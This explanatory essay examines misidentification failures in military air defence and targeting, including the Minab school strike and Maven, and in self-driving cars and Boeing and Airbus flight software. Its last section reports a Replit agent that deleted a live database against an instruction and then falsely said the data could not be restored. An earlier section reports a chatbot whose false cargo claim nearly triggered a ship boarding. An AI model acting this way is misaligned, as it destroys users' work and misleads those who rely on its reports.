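The Defense Science Board directed much of its advice at the Army, which operates the Patriot, but two of its main criticisms applied to all the armed forces: IFF was unreliable, and the Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars did not share and match their tracks well enough. *Gettysburg* had both problems 21 years later. The published findings do not cover what the Navy did with the 2003 recommendations, so any explanation of why they failed is partly inference.

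One likely reason is that newer equipment brought new faults. The US armed forces replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, but a query in a better code does not help if the ship's software fails to display the answer. A ship can also lose its data link, which leaves its crew as isolated as the Patriot crew in Kuwait. If they expect the link to work, they may not realise they have lost it.

The Board's advice to give operators more control would not have helped either, because the crew of *Gettysburg* already had control and used it to fire at the wrong aircraft. Safe corridors for returning jets might have helped, but only if the crew had known where the corridors were and when the jets would use them.

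How organisations handle known faults may matter more than any single repair. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that poor IFF results in exercises had never led to a proper fix. On *Gettysburg*, IFF failed repeatedly for weeks, and the carrier group did little about it. Such faults usually cause no harm because another check still works. If IFF and the data link each miss 1% of friendly aircraft independently, one aircraft in 10,000 goes unidentified. If IFF is down, one in 100 goes unidentified, and if both are down, all of them do. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the group.

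### Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. Early US statements attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which many people took to mean ground-launched missiles. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that officials had not publicly confirmed this.

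Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one had killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba the day before. Fear of another attack may have made the Kuwaiti pilot quicker to fire, but it does not explain how anyone could mistake three large fighters for drones. A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV called the incident "perplexing", because a pilot on air defence should first query the other aircraft's IFF, and the lack of a reply would not by itself justify firing. It is not known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. If the newspaper's account is right, a person fired the missiles, but the newspaper did not report how he identified his targets. Nothing published so far suggests that AI was involved.

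Less is known about the US F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and US forces in the area. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" in a preliminary assessment (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Iran's armed forces also said that another US aircraft had hit it, although an Iranian news agency credited an Iranian air defence system.

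CENTCOM's phrase does not establish the cause. On the same day, the Pentagon replaced "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" as its standard term, so the phrase would also cover a stray missile hitting a correctly identified jet. The military has not disclosed which aircraft or weapon was involved, according to Fakti's *US confirms*. Until the full investigation is complete, nobody outside it can say whether a pilot, a controller or software made the mistake, or whether anyone misidentified the F-16.

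### The drone at Tower 22

The opposite error is to mistake an attacker for a friendly aircraft and let it through. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers and wounded dozens of other people at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. The next day, two anonymous officials said the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

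Within about a week, a preliminary military investigation concluded instead that nobody had detected the drone, according to The Intercept (2024), and officials thought it had flown too low for radar. An account reposted by UAS Vision noted that this appeared to undermine the claim of mistaken identity.

The Army's later investigation, which became public in April 2025, contradicted both accounts. The attacking drone did appear on a screen, as an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the friendly drone as it landed, according to a passage quoted in RedState's *Investigation of Drone Attack on US Base in Jordan Reveals Complacency* (2025). Investigators criticised a failure to query or assess the unidentified aircraft. The friendly drone did matter, as the early report claimed, but because it distracted the team. There is no sign that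 anyone examined the attacking drone and judged it friendly.

The team also had reason to be more alert than usual. Just after 4 a.m., about an hour and a half before the drone hit, the base learned that a Telegram channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack, Stars and Stripes (2025) reports. Senior commanders had also weakened the base's defences. They refused it a system that could shoot down drones four months before the attack, and also refused a request for a better radar, according to Responsible Statecraft. The base had electronic equipment for disrupting drones, but it might not have stopped this one even if the team had identified the drone correctly.

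The screens at Tower 22 and on *Gettysburg* showed the same label, "unknown". The crew at Tower 22 did nothing, while the crew on *Gettysburg* treated the object as hostile. A rule to fire at unknown objects might have saved the soldiers in Jordan, but it would also have endangered the friendly drone and any other aircraft that failed to identify itself. Forbidding crews to fire at unknown objects would have protected the jets over the Red Sea, but would have let through any missile they could not identify. In both cases, the crew should have checked again, for example by turning the camera towards the object or asking the carrier which of its jets were still flying.

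Neither radar nor any other defence detected the drone that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba on 1 March 2026, according to an Army report obtained by the Associated Press and described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). There was therefore no label to check. The soldiers had spent the morning in bunkers until a loudspeaker announced an "all clear" at about 9:38. They took off their helmets and went back to work, and the drone hit about 20 minutes later. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect them, but soldiers said commanders had ignored warnings about the site's weak defences against drones. The lack of a radar detection is good evidence that no drone is present only if the radar would probably have detected one.

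## Outdated records and invented facts in military intelligence

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to identify a Tornado, but planners of attacks on fixed targets, such as bases and factories, can prepare for years. They rely mainly on records of what each site is, and those records may be out of date or may never have been true. During the 2026 US war with Iran, an outdated record contributed to a US missile strike on a school, and a chatbot's false claim nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

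### How a target record goes out of date

A target database is a state estimate. Each entry gives the location and use of a site as of the last check. Buildings rarely move, but people put them to new uses, and the entry stays the same until someone changes it. If a fraction r of sites change use each year, then after t years without a check:

chance that an entry is still right = (1 − r)^t

The table applies this to 1,000 entries that were all correct at the start, using illustrative rates.

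| Sites that change use each year | Wrong entries after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 49 | 96 |
| 2% | 20 | 96 | 183 |

A Kalman filter accounts for possible change in its prediction step by increasing the variance of its estimate until a new measurement arrives. But a database entry that reads "naval facility" looks the same after ten years. Software could attach a date to each entry, along with a probability of being correct that falls over time. If 1% of entries became outdated each year, someone would have to recheck each entry about every five years to keep its chance of being wrong below 5%.

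The US military's central target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

### A school beside a naval base

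On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and later revised the figure to 156.

The school stood next to an IRGC naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up separating the school from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building also disappeared, and the school gained three public entrances. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that the separating walls were finished no later than 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted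 walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website.

At least one US analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged remarks about them in a digital tool that had no connection to the main target database. The Decoder reports that reviewers looked at the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry. The correct information was therefore somewhere in the US intelligence system for almost seven years, much as Norway's letter about its research rocket was somewhere in the Russian government in 1995.

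The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, its age cannot fully explain the mistake, because images from 2019 should already have shown the painted walls and the pitch. Someone still had to check whether the site's use had changed, ideally by comparing the image with an older one, but a person who opens a file labelled as a naval facility has little reason to do this.

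### From the database to the missile

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the US military, gave CENTCOM data with a code that marked the building as military, according to people who briefed The New York Times. CENTCOM officers then used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Intelligence officers are expected to check old data against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

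The site's entry, still labelled as military, went into the Maven Smart System. This software, made by the US data analytics company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan and coordinate strikes in one program. It uses Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to search and summarise documents. The Minab site ended up among the recommended targets for the first day.

In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

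The faster preparation left less time for anyone to find the error in the label, though it did not cause the error. If a careful check of one target takes an hour, one person needs 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to check 1,000 targets. Ten people would need 100 hours each.

CENTCOM's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such teams map the civilians around a target, estimate how many might be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Biden administration had expanded them after a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut several of the Pentagon's teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 staff in total.

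Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the teams out of planning. Reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but there was a fair chance, because a search for civilians near the base could have turned up the school's website.

### Alerts that staff reportedly bypassed

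Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency" (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). According to the Los Angeles Times, some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why.

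These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the alerts appeared in Maven, staff had the warning they were expecting and ignored it. If they appeared in another program earlier in the process, the people who bypassed them may have assumed that a later check would catch any mistakes. Where the alerts appeared matters for the remedy, because a new alert would do little good if the organisation had already decided to ignore the existing ones.

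There was also an optional procedure, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used it.

### What officials said and what is public

Much of this account comes from people who spoke anonymously about an unpublished investigation. They told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months. By June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base, according to Airwars. The Pentagon later said the attack was still under investigation.

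| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base by 2017 | Public satellite images |
| A Tomahawk hit the base next to the school | Video verified by The New York Times |
| The strike on the school killed at least 157 people | Names collected by Airwars |
| The United States hit the school using outdated data | Anonymous officials and others briefed on the inquiry |
| An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 | News reports on the unpublished inquiry |
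| Officials bypassed alerts about old intelligence | Three anonymous sources, through CNN |
| Some staff relied too heavily on Maven | Anonymous officials |
| The United States failed in its duty to verify the target | Published United Nations report |

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike, and another US attack on the same day, amounted to war crimes. The US Department of Defense declined to comment. The duty to verify the target applied whether a person or a program supplied the wrong label.

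### Whether software was at fault

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology had probably not caused the mistake, which they saw as a common human error in wartime. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA used old maps and misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin.

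Albergotti (2026) agrees in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said that the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at the compound again in the day or two before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare images taken at different times. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison.

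Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. Palantir could therefore be right about its obligations, and CENTCOM staff could still have been relying on a check that did not exist.

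The wrong label was probably a human record-keeping error, and nothing published shows that Maven or Claude created it. The officials' later comments to the Los Angeles Times indicate that software still contributed to the strike, because it sped up the planning and some staff trusted it to find faults in its own inputs. The Belgrade bombing shows that an outdated record can lead to deaths without software-accelerated planning or misplaced trust in software. With more targets per day, however, the same proportion of bad records leads to more wrong strikes.

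After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. No error rates are public, so it is not known how many bad targets these checks miss or how many valid ones they wrongly flag.

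The checks also need evidence from outside the target database, such as the tool that held the 2019 note, recent images or public websites. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the database's entries with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch.

### A chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship

Unlike the Minab record, which had once been true, a US intelligence report from the spring of 2026 contained a claim that was false from the start. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the intelligence report circulated across the military and set off plans for action.

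Other outlets relay the details of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted communications and misidentified the material on board, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

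Four people familiar with the incident said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that it came from a chatbot. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

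CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* differs from other accounts in reporting that the analyst, not the chatbot, combined the public and classified material. If the chatbot combined them, the analyst may not have known which documents its answer was based on.

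The war had also made the claim easier to believe, because the United States was fighting Iran partly over its nuclear programme and officials had reason to expect such shipments.

### How a standard format hides weak evidence

Someone reading a chatbot's answer on a screen knows that a chatbot wrote it, and can see the question that prompted it, ask for sources or rephrase the question. The same claim in a standard report looks like an analyst's work. Military officials trust reports of this type, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's account of CNN's story. This trust is reasonable because most of the reports they have read came from people who examined the evidence.

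In a hypothetical example, an AI tool screens 10,000 cargoes, one of which contains nuclear components. The tool correctly flags that cargo but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, so it produces about ten false reports and one true one. Each report therefore has about a 9% chance of being true. If officials know from experience that 95% of standard intelligence reports are right, and nobody tells them that AI wrote this one, they will assume it has a 95% chance of being true.

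If boarding wrongly and failing to board when necessary are equally bad, the threshold for boarding is a 50% probability that the claim is true. The change of format moves the claim from well below this threshold to well above it without adding any evidence. Like setting a Kalman filter's variance too low, this overstates how certain the estimate is.

An analyst writing the report by hand might have caught the error, because describing the evidence for each statement usually means going back to the original documents, in this case the manifest. A language model can fill in the same sections fluently from its own earlier answer. Wide circulation can make the problem worse, because an official who sees the claim in several places may mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

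Officials stopped the operation by tracing the claim to its source. They would have known to trace it much earlier if the report's first page had said that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had checked the manifest. Intelligence experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* said the United States has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Others said that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster.

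### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis published jointly with The Intercept, examines a longer record. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the present system, trained its early models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The military introduced the models at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after more than a decade of covert US operations there. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose with the introduction of AI, and saw no evidence that the technology had reduced it.

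The underlying numbers are small and disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared US actions since 2007 and estimates that they and other likely US actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians in 37 incidents. The US military admits to five deaths. At roughly two incidents a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year out of seven, with no change in targeting. A single strike that kills many people can also account for most of a death toll.

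The civilian casualty counts from US Africa Command and Airwars both have known weaknesses. US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command may have been counting all men of military age as combatants, which would hide civilian deaths. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars attributes some strikes by other forces to the United States.

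If Airwars overcounted by the same proportion before and after December 2017, the overcount would not explain the rise. But the critics suspect that the attribution problem has been growing, which could make harm appear to rise when it did not.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration gave commanders more freedom to strike in Somalia. The Nation's *Death From Above* links this freedom to civilian deaths because the United States had little reliable information from the ground. More strikes under looser rules would probably kill more civilians with or without AI. Comparing deaths per strike would correct for the number of strikes but not for the change in rules.

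In April 2018, a US drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and her daughter. A secret US investigation, described in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, blamed a combination of faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team that considered itself inexperienced. Maven had reached Somalia by then, but all these problems could have occurred without it.

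Shabibi's analysis therefore cannot show that AI caused the rise. To test that, researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The military has classified the number of strikes that Maven assisted. A spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If that is true, the military could not make the comparison either, and it has no good basis for claiming that AI has reduced civilian harm.

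### The case that AI makes targeting more accurate

Minab provides some of the best evidence for the opposing view. People missed changes that were visible from space, and they missed or failed to record public information about the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented the strike, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake because it can take in far more information than a human-led system. A program could check 1,000 sites against public listings in minutes, while a person would need weeks.

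Shabibi's article describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. While most US surveillance was watching the compound, the AI system Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, in which two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection of a vehicle was correct, but it could not show that the people inside were a threat.

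Direct measurements are less favourable to AI. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. A general involved blamed the training data. These figures are at least two years old, so they are weak evidence about the models Maven uses now.

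A classifier that is less accurate than human analysts could still be useful as a second check. If analysts are wrong 16% of the time, Maven is wrong 40% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same object only about 6% of the time. An analyst could look again whenever the two disagreed. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because fog and camouflage mislead both. An analyst who sees Maven's answer first may also accept it without checking, as experiments on automation bias have found in other settings.

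Better accuracy per target would also not guarantee fewer deaths. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If 1% of 1,000 targets are wrong, there are 10 mistakes a day. If the error rate halves but planners use all 5,000 targets, there are 25.

The evidence therefore supports using AI to check existing records more strongly than using it to propose new targets. An analyst loses some time when a program wrongly questions a military site, but people can die if it wrongly confirms that a school is a naval base. The functions Palantir added after Minab check existing records, and publishing their error rates would provide much better evidence than either side has now.

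### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

In the US cases, people still approved the action. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that selected its own target killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student. According to Digital Trends' summary of a New York Times investigation, human operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, and onboard software then chose the exact object to attack, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to reach its target and exploded nearby.

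Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, and Ukrainian officials said its code showed which types of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack. An expert cited by The New York Times called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting system killed civilians.

On this account, the software was built to find a certain kind of object near a place people had chosen, and it seems to have found one, so it probably did not misread the scene. The failure came afterwards, on the way to the target. Digital Trends does not explain the miss. The drone may have misjudged its own position, which would be an error in state estimation, or it may have had a mechanical fault or been hit.

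Perfect information about the petrol station would probably not have saved the people near it. The operators had sent an explosive drone to a civilian site in a city, and nothing reported so far suggests that the software had a rule to call off the attack if people were nearby. A direct hit on propane tanks might have killed more people. The main fault was in the choice of target and in what the designers had programmed the system to do.

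## Misread surroundings in cars, aircraft and software agents

Civilian accidents often leave better evidence than military ones because investigators can obtain and publish the machine's recordings. Recordings from self-driving cars and airliners show where an estimate went wrong and what the system did next. Similar records from AI agents show that a false belief does not always explain the harm.

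### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her from then on.

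| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
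| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software had the woman's position throughout, but whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software either assumed that she was standing still or assigned her the usual goal of her new class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to follow the lane, which would have taken her safely past the car.

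This motion data did not depend on the label. A woman walking steadily across a road follows the same path whether software classifies her as a vehicle or a bicycle, so a tracker that kept her past positions could have predicted the crossing without classifying her correctly.

Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalkers, although Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

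### The one-second delay

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

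Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Needless braking can itself cause crashes. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB does not link those crashes to false alarms.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

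The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each fault contributed to the harm. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds. It could therefore have stopped if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle. The wrong estimate had made the collision unavoidable by 1.2 seconds before impact, but the decision rule made it more severe. If the car had begun braking at once, with the faster build-up of braking force that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39.

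The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

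The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to guard against such inattention.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, allow for jaywalkers and brake without the one-second delay. It also kept Volvo's system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. A correct estimate that early would have prevented the emergency, so the delay would not have mattered.

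### The Cruise car that pulled over

A self-driving car's estimate of its surroundings can also be correct until a collision and wrong afterwards. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Fortune (2024).

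Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, so its report is not fully independent. Exponent's technical findings are easier to trust because they are unflattering to Cruise.

Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before it hit her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). She then fell mostly out of view of the taxi's laser sensor. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked her. It also mistook the impact for a side collision.

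The software was designed to pull over to the kerb after a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software also misjudged the taxi's position and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Pulling over was therefore unnecessary even if the collision had been minor. There was nothing wrong with the sensors or the car's maintenance.

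### Why a safe response depends on the estimate

Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision because a car stopped in traffic may cause a second crash. But if a person is trapped under the car, pulling over drags them and could kill them. Engineers can call a manoeuvre safe only for the circumstances they considered, and the car has to estimate whether those circumstances hold.

Under the threshold rule, if dragging someone is 100 times as bad as blocking a lane unnecessarily, a car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 1%. This taxi had just hit something and had lost track of a pedestrian who had been right in front of it, so the chance was far above 1%, however the software classified the collision. According to IoT World Today, the published review said that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not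 have driven on without investigating.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. Staying still is a better default after hitting a pedestrian, but it would be dangerous on a railway crossing. The fallback controllers that engineers add to limit the damage from a wrong estimate also have to suit the car's real situation.

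Cruise told some regulators only that the taxi had stopped after the impact, according to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because officials said it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the side of an aircraft's nose. It turns with the airflow to measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

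Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose rise more easily at high angles of attack. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the measured angle of attack was too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

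On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21° too high. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that a repair shop in Florida had probably miscalibrated the sensor, which mechanics had fitted the day before. Once the crew raised the flaps, the error reached the tail in a few steps:

1. MCAS read the false angle and moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
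2. The captain used the electric trim switches to raise the nose again, which stopped MCAS.
3. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS checked the same sensor, found the angle still too high and started again.

The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In a real approach to a stall, pushing the nose down lowers the angle of attack until no further correction is needed. Here, the sensor's constant error of 21° kept the reading too high even as the nose went down. The software also kept no record of its earlier commands, so it could not use their failure to bring the reading back to normal as evidence that the sensor was wrong.

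The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew cut the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. Their report left out this step and the stall warning that had sounded for most of the flight, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Soon after takeoff, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, while the right one read about 15°. An airliner could not climb away from a runway at the higher angle, so that reading alone was reason to distrust the left sensor. US and French investigators thought a bird had probably broken the sensor's vane, while Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault in their final report.

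The Ethiopian crew also cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then, the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. This check is similar to, but simpler than, the sensor voting used on aircraft with three or more sensors. MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to raise the nose with the control column alone. The comparison would have caught the error on both flights, and the other two changes would limit the harm if both sensors were wrong at the same time.

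### Corrupted flight data on the Airbus A320

Flight data can also become corrupted after the sensors have measured it correctly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little height, but it diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital.

Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 aircraft could be affected. On 28 November, the European Union's aviation regulator issued an emergency directive about the computer that controls the A320's elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. Airlines had to fix the computer before the aircraft's next passenger flight. The regulator warned that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators enough to overload the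 aircraft's structure. For most aircraft, the fix was to reinstall an earlier version of the software.

The directive relied on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, so it called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Comparing two angle-of-attack sensors would not have protected against this kind of fault, because the corruption would have happened inside the computer that used their data. The suspected malfunction resembles NORAD's false alarm of June 1980, when the sensors worked but a chip further along changed the numbers.

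### Software agents that misjudge what they are changing

A software agent has to infer what kind of system it is working on from file names, error messages and its instructions, so it can easily mistake a live system for a copy.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent made by the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, despite his instruction to change nothing. The agent wrote that it had seen empty results and run a command without permission. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. Misreading the database also does not explain why the agent violated the instruction.

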